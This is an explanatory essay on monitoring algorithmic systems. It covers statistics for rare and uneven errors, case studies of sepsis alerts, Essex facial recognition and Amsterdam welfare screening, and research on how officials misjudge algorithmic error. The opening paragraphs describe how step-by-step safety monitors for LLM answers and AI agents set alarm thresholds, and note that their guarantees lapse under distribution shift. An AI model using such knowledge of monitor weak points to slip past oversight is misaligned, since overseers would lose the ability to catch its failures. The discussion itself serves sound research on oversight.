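Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a second model to score a language model's answer step by step, and raise an alarm when a score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using past answers that people or another model have labelled. The method limits how often the monitor interrupts a good answer, either on average or, in a stricter version, with high probability. It adds a margin of 1/(*n* + 1) for a set of *n* past answers, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 of them. In tests on mathematics and harmful conversations, this simple rule did about as well as more complex sequential tests and caught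 failures earlier. But it depends on a good score, and in one set of conversations it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as past ones. It no longer applies once an authority's cases have changed, which is when the authority most needs a monitor.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting method to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The software learns simple warning signs from past runs, bets on how often they will appear in a new run, and intervenes once the evidence is strong enough. On a set of programming tasks, this reduced the text the agents processed by 34%, but it stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. The method places mathematical bounds on both needless interventions and missed failures, assuming no systematic change between past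 and future runs, either among those that need intervention or among those that don't.

A monitor can instead keep learning. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) update a robot's failure monitor after every task and move its alarm threshold after every success. Over *N* successes, the share with a needless alarm stays within 21/*N* of the target, even if conditions change. With a target of 10%, that share is between about 8% and 12% after 1,000 successes, but after 100 it could be anywhere from 0% to 31%. Because the bound covers the whole history, the monitor could do badly for weeks after a change and still meet it. The bound also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures. On recorded runs of real robots, the updated monitor ranked failures better than a frozen one.

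This method requires knowing the correct outcome of every task. An operator can see whether a robot picked up a cup, but a benefits agency seldom learns whether it was right to refuse a claim.

Monitoring an algorithm's inputs doesn't require waiting for outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of hospital AI, looks for changes in patient data using a rolling 14-day window. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, but it did detect one when the numbers of two other blood tests changed at another hospital. A shift in the inputs is a good reason to bring forward an audit, but it doesn't show that errors have increased.

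These methods could stop some bad decisions sooner in a system like the agency's, but the agency would still need the random audit to establish how many get through.

### Errors too rare to chart

An agency learns little from audits about errors that are rare but severe, such as cutting off the income of someone who then loses their home. Suppose staff check 1,000 random decisions and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors.

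At 40,000 decisions a week, 0.3% is 120 serious errors. To lower the upper limit to four a week, the agency would need to review 30,000 cases without finding a serious error, which would take 75 weeks at 400 cases a week.

It makes more sense to look for serious errors among all the decisions, using complaints, emergency payments or reports from advice charities. Suppose the agency expects to hear of one serious error per 100,000 decisions, or 0.4 a week. If errors occur independently, it would hear of three or more in a week by chance less than once in two years. This calculation is valid only if reporting is steady, and a newspaper story can prompt people to report many old cases at once.

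Officials can sometimes identify a real fault from a single case, without counting errors. One refused therapy bill exposed the wrong tax number in the American insurer's software. When a case reveals a mechanism that will affect other people, waiting for a statistically significant number of victims is a mistake.

### The sepsis alerts in Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, software from the medical records company Epic Systems, to warn staff of patients who might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scored patients from 0 to 100, and the hospital set the alert threshold at 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said they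 were getting far too many.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call this dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off.

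Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts the sepsis model would have produced across four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

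Cancelled operations explain part of this, because they removed healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% and would not have changed the number of alerts. The remaining rise came from sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both.

A control chart could have picked up the change early. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0% and never left the range from 8.5% to 9.6%. In the week starting seven days after the first case it was 10.6%, above a three-sigma limit of about 10%. The number of alerts that week was an ordinary 911, so a chart of the raw count would have shown nothing. (This is a rough calculation, because many of the same patients are in hospital on successive days and the figures combine 24 hospitals.)

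The chart could not have shown that the alerts had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The committee's explanation is medically plausible but unproven. The pause was easier to defend than the explanation, because even accurate alerts help little when nurses can't respond to them.

The model also had a large common-cause problem before the pandemic. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an earlier validation in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. That validation used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Waiting for the pandemic to pass and switching the alerts back on would have returned the model to that poor performance.

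In 2022, Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. At Michigan the new figure was 13%, so most flags there were still false alarms. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version.

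## When errors fall unevenly across groups

A system can keep to its accepted error rate overall and still fail one group badly. Suppose a benefit check wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 eligible claimants, which is the 5% error rate the agency accepted. If 500 of the 10,000 recently moved house and the check wrongly flags 120 of them, the error rate is 24% for people who moved and 4% for everyone else. A control chart of the overall rate would not show this, so the agency needs to track a separate rate for people who moved.

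### Searching many groups

Comparing many groups, such as those defined by age, sex, ethnicity, district and household type, raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing every week does. If a system has no bias, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false alarm. Real groups overlap, so the exact figure will differ, but an agency that tests 20 groups should still expect about one false alarm on average.

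The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each gap must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. But this makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 60% of one group and 45% of another. For two groups of *n* people each, with an overall rate of *p*, the test statistic is

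*z* = gap / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and a value beyond about 2 counts as significant at the 5% level.

| People in each group | *z* | Chance of a gap this large if there is no true difference | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 13% | −4 to 34 points |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.3% | 5 to 25 points |

The gap is 15 points in both rows, but it is statistically significant only in the larger sample. A non-significant result therefore doesn't mean there is no difference. With 50 people in each group, the test would miss a true 15-point gap about two times in three. Even the result from the larger sample narrowly fails the Bonferroni standard for 20 groups.

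An agency can avoid much of this trouble by naming in advance the few groups it has reason to worry about. It can still search the others, but it should treat any gap it finds there as a suspicion to test on new data, where a chance gap is unlikely to reappear. It should also publish the range for each gap, since a range from −4 to 34 points does not rule out a large gap.

### Two tests of facial recognition in Essex

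Police in Essex, a county east of London, began using live facial recognition in August 2024. Cameras scan passers-by, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of about 2,000 people who are wanted, missing or at risk. The software alerts officers when a face's similarity score reaches a threshold, which the force set at 55. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts (false positives) but lets more people on the list pass unnoticed.

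Essex Police commissioned two independent tests of its live facial recognition software, Corsight Apollo 4. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of the technology, reports that the system recognised men more often than women at a threshold of 55. If 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, it would recognise about ten more of the Black people than of the white people. Overall, it recognised 50.7% of those on the list, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

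The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the other test, reported in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It ran the software on footage from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 recruits had each walked past the cameras about ten times. The system recognised them 89.3% of the time, with rates ranging from 86.5% for white men to 94.3% for Black men. A statistical test across all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a p-value of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. The laboratory therefore reported no significant difference.

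This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a test across six groups can easily miss one group that differs from the rest. Comparing only Black men with white men, using the published averages and standard errors, gives a *z* of about 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.002. Six groups form 15 pairs, so a fair correction for picking the widest gap is to multiply the p-value by 15, which still gives only about 0.03. But the software may not have caused the whole gap, because more of the Black recruits took part on 28 July 2022, when the system recognised 93% of people, compared with 84% on the worst day.

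The two tests may have measured the same underlying difference. When recognition rates are near 50%, a ten-point gap, such as 56% against 46%, means one group's odds of recognition are about 1.5 times the other's. The laboratory's rates for all Black and all white recruits, 90.8% and 87.6%, give an odds ratio of 1.4. The laboratory's gap in percentage points is smaller because rates near 100% have less room to differ. In November 2025, the force's ethics committee advised against ignoring either study and sensibly suggested asking both teams together why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

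### False alerts and the threshold

Both teams recorded few false alerts at the force's threshold. The Cambridge test produced six, four of them involving Black participants, who made up 23.8% of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that the researchers called the imbalance unlikely to be due to chance alone, but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the six alerts were independent, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but they may not have been, because the actors walked past repeatedly. In the laboratory's test, all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three people.

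Seven alerts are too few to compare groups, as the National Physical Laboratory acknowledged. Lower thresholds produce more alerts, which makes groups easier to compare. The figures below are for a watchlist of 180,000 images, which makes false alerts about 90 times as common as the force's own list would.

| Threshold | Black men recognised | White men recognised | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white women |
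|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 10.2% | 0.2% |

At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences in false alerts were statistically significant. The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, but the result at 40 would have remained significant if it had. The lower thresholds also narrow the gap in recognition between Black and white men but widen the gap in false alerts between Black and white women.

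The laboratory judged the system equitable at 55 because it found no significant differences there. This criterion is flawed because a smaller test is easier to pass. The force's April 2026 procedure (Essex Police, 2026) has the same flaw. It ordinarily requires a threshold at or above the value where no bias is "detected", and a small enough test would detect none at any threshold.

### The pause and the decision to run at 55

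The force stopped using the system on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when Britain's information commissioner published an audit. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) quotes the force as saying it paused because of potential bias. Jennings lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study but also gives a more immediate reason, which is that the system produced three false alerts in nine days after only one in the previous year. The force later blamed all three on poor images. One of the images, however, was more than twice the recommended file size, though it showed a missing child in profile.

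Before restarting, the force asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, about thresholds. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports that he saw no case for a threshold above 55, because the system would miss dangerous offenders, or for one below 50 without an exceptional need. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise recognition by 1.7 points and false alerts by 0.23 points, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile.

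His caution makes sense, because very few passers-by are on the watchlist. An average deployment scanned about 34,000 faces and produced fewer than five correct alerts, so a threshold of 51 would add only about one correct alert every 11 deployments. If the 0.23 points refer to the laboratory's large watchlist, that threshold would also add nearly one false alert per deployment with the force's smaller watchlist. The actual increase in false alerts would probably be lower, because the laboratory's rates predict about 50 false alerts over the force's first 76 deployments and the force recorded four.

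The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At the earlier rate of four in 2.6 million, there was a better than even chance of seeing no false matches, so this isn't evidence of improvement.

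Those involved interpreted the evidence differently. The force concluded that neither study showed disproportionate false identifications, and that running the software at 55 was equitable. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that Black offenders' greater chance of being identified warranted further investigation. The commissioner's office said the force must reduce the risks before resuming, though its audit found a reasonable level of assurance on data protection. It also recommended that all forces routinely test for bias. Big Brother Watch said the force had taken the company's claims at face value and deployed a system it had not tested.

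I think the choice of 55 was reasonable, but the claim of no disparity was too strong. The force's review of its past deployments found no disparity after an alert. That review can't show whom the cameras missed, and the force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. Big Brother Watch also overstated its case, since the force had run a two-day trial with its own officers in July 2024. But the first independent test of the force's own set-up took place six months after deployments began, which supports the campaigners' complaint about timing.

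In another case, stronger evidence of bias led the government to do more. After the same laboratory found bias in a different algorithm, which police use to search stored images, the government bought a replacement, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*.

### Who is harmed when a system recognises one group better

A false alert harms the person officers stop. It is less clear who is harmed when the system correctly recognises more Black people than white people, since everyone it correctly recognises is on the list for a reason.

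One answer is that the law is enforced more heavily against one group. If 100 Black and 100 white people with the same outstanding warrant walk past, police will arrest more of the Black people, even though both groups are equally guilty. If past policing has also put a disproportionate number of Black people on the watchlist, the two effects multiply.

For missing people, the disadvantage is reversed. A vulnerable teenager benefits from being found, so the lower recognition rate for white teenagers and girls harms them. Failing to recognize an offender also harms the offender's victims. Higher accuracy can help or harm a group depending on what officials do with a match, so an agency should examine arrests and welfare checks separately.

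### Why one gap can replace another

The threshold dilemma in Essex concerned two gaps in one piece of software. A more general conflict arises whenever base rates differ between groups.

Suppose a benefit check examines 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 people in group A and 100 in group B are ineligible. In each group, the check flags 80% of the ineligible people, and half of the people it flags are ineligible.

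| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 80 |
| Eligible people | 800 | 900 |
| Share of eligible people wrongly flagged | 20% | 8.9% |

Half of the flags in each group are correct, but an eligible person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The agency could equalise that risk by reducing group A's wrong flags to 71. If the check still caught 160 ineligible people there, 69% of group A's flags would be correct, compared with 50% of group B's. An official who gave every flag the same weight would then be too suspicious of flagged people in group B.

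A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be ineligible, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score cannot also balance errors across groups for both eligible and ineligible people, unless the groups have the same proportion of ineligible people or the predictions are perfect.

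The proof helped to explain how both sides' claims could be true in a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The software's developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

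An agency cannot use the theorem to excuse every gap. Recorded base rates may be wrong, because an agency that investigates one group more often will find more errors in it. Even when perfect equality is impossible, an agency can often narrow a large gap. It has to decide which error matters most. When a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, I would prioritize the share of eligible people wrongly flagged, because those people bear the harm.

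### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made a similar choice when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers had been selecting applications by their own judgement, and the city hoped the model would find more errors while putting fewer people through needless investigations.

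The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous applications, and excluded nationality, sex and age. Its first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Excluding nationality does not remove its influence if other characteristics are correlated with it. The training data also had selective labels, because they came only from past investigations.

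The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the data. It gave less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western background had made significant errors, and more weight to cases in which applicants with a Western background had done so. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and characteristics common among migrants. In tests, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

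In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

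The reversal is hard to interpret. Ordinary applicants differ from people staff have already decided to investigate, so a correction that works for one population may overshoot in another. Some of the reversal may also have been chance, because the pilot was small and the city compared several groups. The decision to stop didn't depend on the bias figures, because the city wanted fewer needless investigations and better selection, and the pilot gave it no reason to expect either. But stopping didn't guarantee fair treatment, because caseworkers went back to selecting applications by judgement and may also be biased.

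### Levelling down

An authority can always make a system equal across groups by making it worse. Essex Police could close the gap in recognition rates by discarding enough correct alerts for Black men to bring their rate down from 94% to white men's 86%, but the system would not recognise any more white men. Switching the cameras off would also close the gap, by reducing both rates to zero.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, he argued, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, which seems absurd. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many technical methods for making algorithms fair level down in practice. They recommend setting minimum standards for every group, which would require developers to improve performance for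 the group the system serves worst. In Essex, that would mean requiring a recognition rate of, say, 90% for everybody.

Some egalitarians, such as the philosopher Larry Temkin, accept Parfit's conclusion but deny that it is absurd. They value equality alongside other things, so they can say that levelling down makes a situation better in one respect but worse overall. This is a good defence of equality as a value, but it doesn't give an official a reason to level down.

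When a public system imposes burdens, making it less powerful doesn't make everyone worse off. At a threshold of 63, the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false alerts for any group, while the recognition rate fell to 83%. Police would find fewer people, but innocent passers-by would be less likely to be stopped, and Black women would probably benefit most. By contrast, a medical test that detected fewer illnesses would harm the patients themselves.

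Levelling down temporarily can also be worthwhile to put pressure on a supplier. After the Cambridge results, the force asked Corsight to improve its software, and the company said it had reduced the gap in recognition. But the force cites only the company's confirmation, and a pause does little for fairness unless someone independently tests the new version before the cameras go back on.

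## Why people react too strongly or too weakly to signs of error

Essex Police paused its cameras after three false alerts in nine days, while New Zealand's benefits ministry received complaints for three months before its leaders learned of the problem. The two had different evidence, but psychologists have found that people also misjudge signs of change in predictable ways.

### System neglect

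In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked people to judge whether a hidden process had changed. A computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Participants saw only the balls and estimated the chance that the computer had switched.

A blue ball is a sign that the computer may have switched bins, but how strong a sign depends on how different the bins are and how often the computer switches. Participants knew both figures, yet they focused too much on the balls and too little on the system that produced them. Massey and Wu call this system neglect.

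*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) illustrates this with two blue balls drawn in a row. In a stable, noisy system, the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%, and one bin is 60% red and the other is 60% blue. In an unstable, precise system, the chance of a switch is 20%, and one bin is 90% red and the other is 90% blue. The table shows how often two blue balls would appear in 10,000 runs of each system.

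| Runs that begin with two blue balls | Stable and noisy | Unstable and precise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first draw | 180 | 1,620 |
| Switch before the second draw | 114 | 144 |
| No switch | 1,444 | 64 |
| Total | 1,738 | 1,828 |
| Share with a switch | 17% | 96% |

Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the stable system and underreacts in the unstable one. Li and colleagues give 92% for the unstable system, but that figure is correct when the chance of a switch is 10%.

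If a benefits agency receives two angry letters about a rule that nobody has changed for years, the letters are weak evidence of a new fault. The evidence is much stronger if two random audits find errors just after a supplier's update. An official who responds to both with the same moderate concern will investigate the letters too much and the audit results too little.

Massey and Wu built on work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 70% of the time or one that lands tails 70% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is better evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, although four in five looks more convincing. Only the margin of heads over tails matters here. It is four after the 60 tosses and three after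 the five, so the chance that the coin favours heads is 97% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Experience did little to correct system neglect. Massey and Wu had changed the system after every trial, so participants had little chance to get used to one. Li and colleagues instead assigned each of 240 students to one of 12 systems for 20 trials of ten draws each. After every trial the students learned when the switch had happened, and they earned more for better estimates. Of 48 pairwise comparisons between systems, 43 fitted system neglect, and 40 still did in the last four trials.

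The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for perfect calculation and $8 for answering 50% every time. They did most of their learning in systems with precise signals. In some of the other systems, the response that would have earned the most on one trial did badly on the next, so the feedback was a poor guide.

Officials probably have less chance to learn than these students did, because they seldom find out exactly when a fault began. They also may not know how often their systems change or how reliable complaints are. We can't tell from the experiments whether officials overreact or underreact overall, because system neglect predicts only the conditions under which each mistake will be more common.

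### Algorithm aversion

People may also judge a mistake differently when they know that software made it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, summarises this line of research. When people didn't know how well a human adviser or an algorithm performed, they had no preference between them. After seeing the adviser make mistakes, they reduced their reliance on it more if it was an algorithm than if it was a person.

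This can be costly if the people who take over make more mistakes than the algorithm did.

Later experiments limit the finding. Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that when an algorithm could learn from its mistakes, people did not penalize it more heavily than a human adviser. Dietvorst and colleagues found that giving people some control over an algorithm made them more willing to use it. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice from the start, particularly for numerical estimates.

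In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue that people avoid algorithms partly because they forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Other causes include a wish to stay in control and a belief that experts know things an algorithm can't use. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that preferring a person is clearly a mistake only when the algorithm performs better. If nobody has compared the two, the preference may be right.

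People also have good reason to take some software errors more seriously than human ones. A tired clerk who mistypes a tax number will probably get the next one right, whereas software with the wrong number in its records will repeat the error until somebody corrects the record. Berger's result suggests that people are partly responding to this difference. But they mistakenly treat every software error as if it will repeat, including the ordinary wrong predictions that even a good model makes.

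### When one system's failure counts against others

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants to test whether people hold one algorithm's failure against other algorithms, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

In one study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

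The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. It was 0.36 in this study and ranged from about 0.34 to 0.65 across the main studies. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means that about 60% of the time, a random person who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than one who read about a human. At 0.65, the figure is 68%, so the two groups' ratings still overlap a lot.

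Longoni and colleagues attribute transference, the tendency to generalize one algorithm's failure to others, to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 versus 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the transference. People who worked in technology showed the effect too, and it did not vary with scores on a 16-question test about algorithms. It was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology.

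Two changes to the story removed the effect:

- **Different systems.** Some participants read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. They rated the next algorithm at 4.64 and the next person at 4.45, a gap that chance could easily produce.
- **Human oversight.** Other participants read that the next algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. The rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30, which was no worse than the 4.60 for a person working alone.

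Longoni and colleagues think human oversight works because people stop seeing the algorithm as part of an alien group. A simpler explanation is that people expect a reviewer to catch the errors, though reviewers may often miss them.

Transference is an overreaction only if the systems are different. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms usually are, because agencies build their own or hire separate contractors. But some agencies and hospitals buy the same product. News that Epic's sepsis model had performed badly at one hospital, for example, was relevant to every other hospital that used it. An official who hears about a failure elsewhere should ask whether her own system shares its supplier, data or design before pausing it or dismissing the news.

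The effect could also cost people money they are owed. Parents and pregnant women rated how unlikely they would be to apply for a family benefit if they needed it. The average was 3.97 out of 7 after they read about another state's faulty algorithm, compared with 2.93 after they read about a faulty employee there. The situation was hypothetical, but a public agency should worry that a fault in another state's algorithm could deter its own applicants.

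### Trusting a faulty system

Other research suggests that people react too weakly to algorithmic error. In *Automation Bias in Public Policy?*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as relying too much on an algorithm's predictions despite warning signs in other information.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when pilots watch their automated displays and stop looking for other signs of trouble. An error of commission occurs when a person acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Earlier studies found that time pressure and complicated tasks can make people rely on software too much, while being accountable to others for a decision makes them rely on it less.

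Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing how readily people followed an algorithm and a human expert in a scenario from Dutch education policy. The comparison matters because someone who accepts an algorithm's bad advice may be too trusting of advice from any source. Their later published results showed no greater deference to the algorithm. In one sample, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, a pattern called selective adherence, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not reappear among civil servants.

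Research by the economist Alex Albright, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found that judges in American bail courts overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges who do this would struggle to notice when software overstates the risk of Black defendants, because its mistakes match their own judgement.

People also feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, according to experiments by Yochanan Bigman and others that Longoni and colleagues cite. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because someone can stop trusting software's predictions without thinking the software meant any harm. But outrage helps push agencies to fix problems, so an agency could face little pressure to repair a system that few people trust.

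### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores most reports from 1 to 20 for risk. If a report scores 18 or more for the risk that a child will be removed from home, the software flags it, and the worker can decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

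The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores because database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close, but the error created a rare chance to see how officials use a faulty system.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the score workers saw with the score they should have seen for 10,946 reports from after the launch. The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, up from 65% before the launch, and 49% of the others, down from 61%.

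But workers were more likely to investigate reports whose displayed scores were too low than reports with the same true scores displayed correctly. Those investigations were also more likely to lead to services for the family or to reopen an old case. The workers therefore seem to have avoided errors of omission.

The evidence on errors of commission is less reassuring. In 41 cases, the software mistakenly displayed a flag. Workers appeared to investigate these cases more often than similar ones, and the investigations led to services less often. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a rule that makes flags harder to reject could plausibly have this effect.

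The workers may deserve less credit for the good result than they seem to. The miscalculations did not affect families at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce them. Reports with scores that were too low may have involved more serious allegations, which workers would have investigated whatever score they saw.

Workers could look up the correct family history in the county's records, and many had learned to screen calls before the software arrived. Officials elsewhere may lack these advantages, and someone who sees only a score is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

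Good overrides can also hide a fault. If experienced workers quietly make up for it, their managers may take longer to discover it.

### An experiment with Swiss caseworkers

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports on an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg from October 2013 to February 2014. Software predicted how long each of 3,183 newly registered job seekers would stay unemployed. The 86 caseworkers saw the predictions for a randomly chosen half of the job seekers. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

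The canton had wanted to help people with long predictions, but caseworkers were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month when they saw a short one. People with short predictions then found work faster, and their later earnings did not suffer. Those with long predictions gained little.

The software's predictions deserved almost no attention, because they explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. If the software predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged about 4 days. The caseworkers did not know how inaccurate the predictions were.

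This looks like system neglect, since the caseworkers saw a clear number but not its reliability. However, the predictions changed their behaviour more clearly than their beliefs. About three months later, caseworkers who had seen a prediction had revised their own estimates only slightly more than those who had not. (Arni and Körtner had both estimates for only 37% of cases, and by then the caseworkers had learned a lot from the job seekers themselves.)

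Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. When somebody stays unemployed for a long time, a caseworker can normally say the case was hard. That excuse is less convincing if the supervisor can see that the software predicted a quick return to work.

In their model, a caseworker expects a person to be unemployed for *b* days without extra help, and effort *e* reduces this to *b*(1 − *e*). The software predicts *p* days, and the supervisor tolerates up to *κp*. To avoid blame, the caseworker needs

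*e* ≥ 1 − *κp*/*b*.

Suppose *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days. If the software predicts 150, she needs no extra effort. If it predicts 80, she has to shorten the expected spell by 20%, which may be achievable. If it predicts 20, she would have to shorten it by 80%, and she may decide it isn't worth trying. The model therefore implies that effort should rise most when the software and the caseworker both predict a short spell, which is what happened.

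When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not arrange more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This supports the blame explanation over the obvious alternative, that caseworkers prefer easy cases. However, Arni and Körtner did not measure fear of blame and had to assume that supervisors took the predictions into account. They also found a clear change in only one of the four kinds of caseworker behaviour they examined, so chance may have contributed to the result.

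### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame can also make officials follow an algorithm they doubt. A judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score will have to explain herself if the defendant commits another crime, while a judge who followed the score can point to it. Albright (2023), cited by Arni and Körtner, found that judges followed bail recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame.

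The public may not offer that protection. In experiments that began in 2021, about 4,200 American adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunken accident. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others she followed or rejected an algorithm's advice.

In the first two samples, readers blamed the judge slightly more when she had followed the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or rejected its advice (by about 6%) than when she had decided alone. The difference between following and rejecting was not statistically significant. In a third sample, neither following nor rejecting the algorithm drew significantly more blame than deciding alone.

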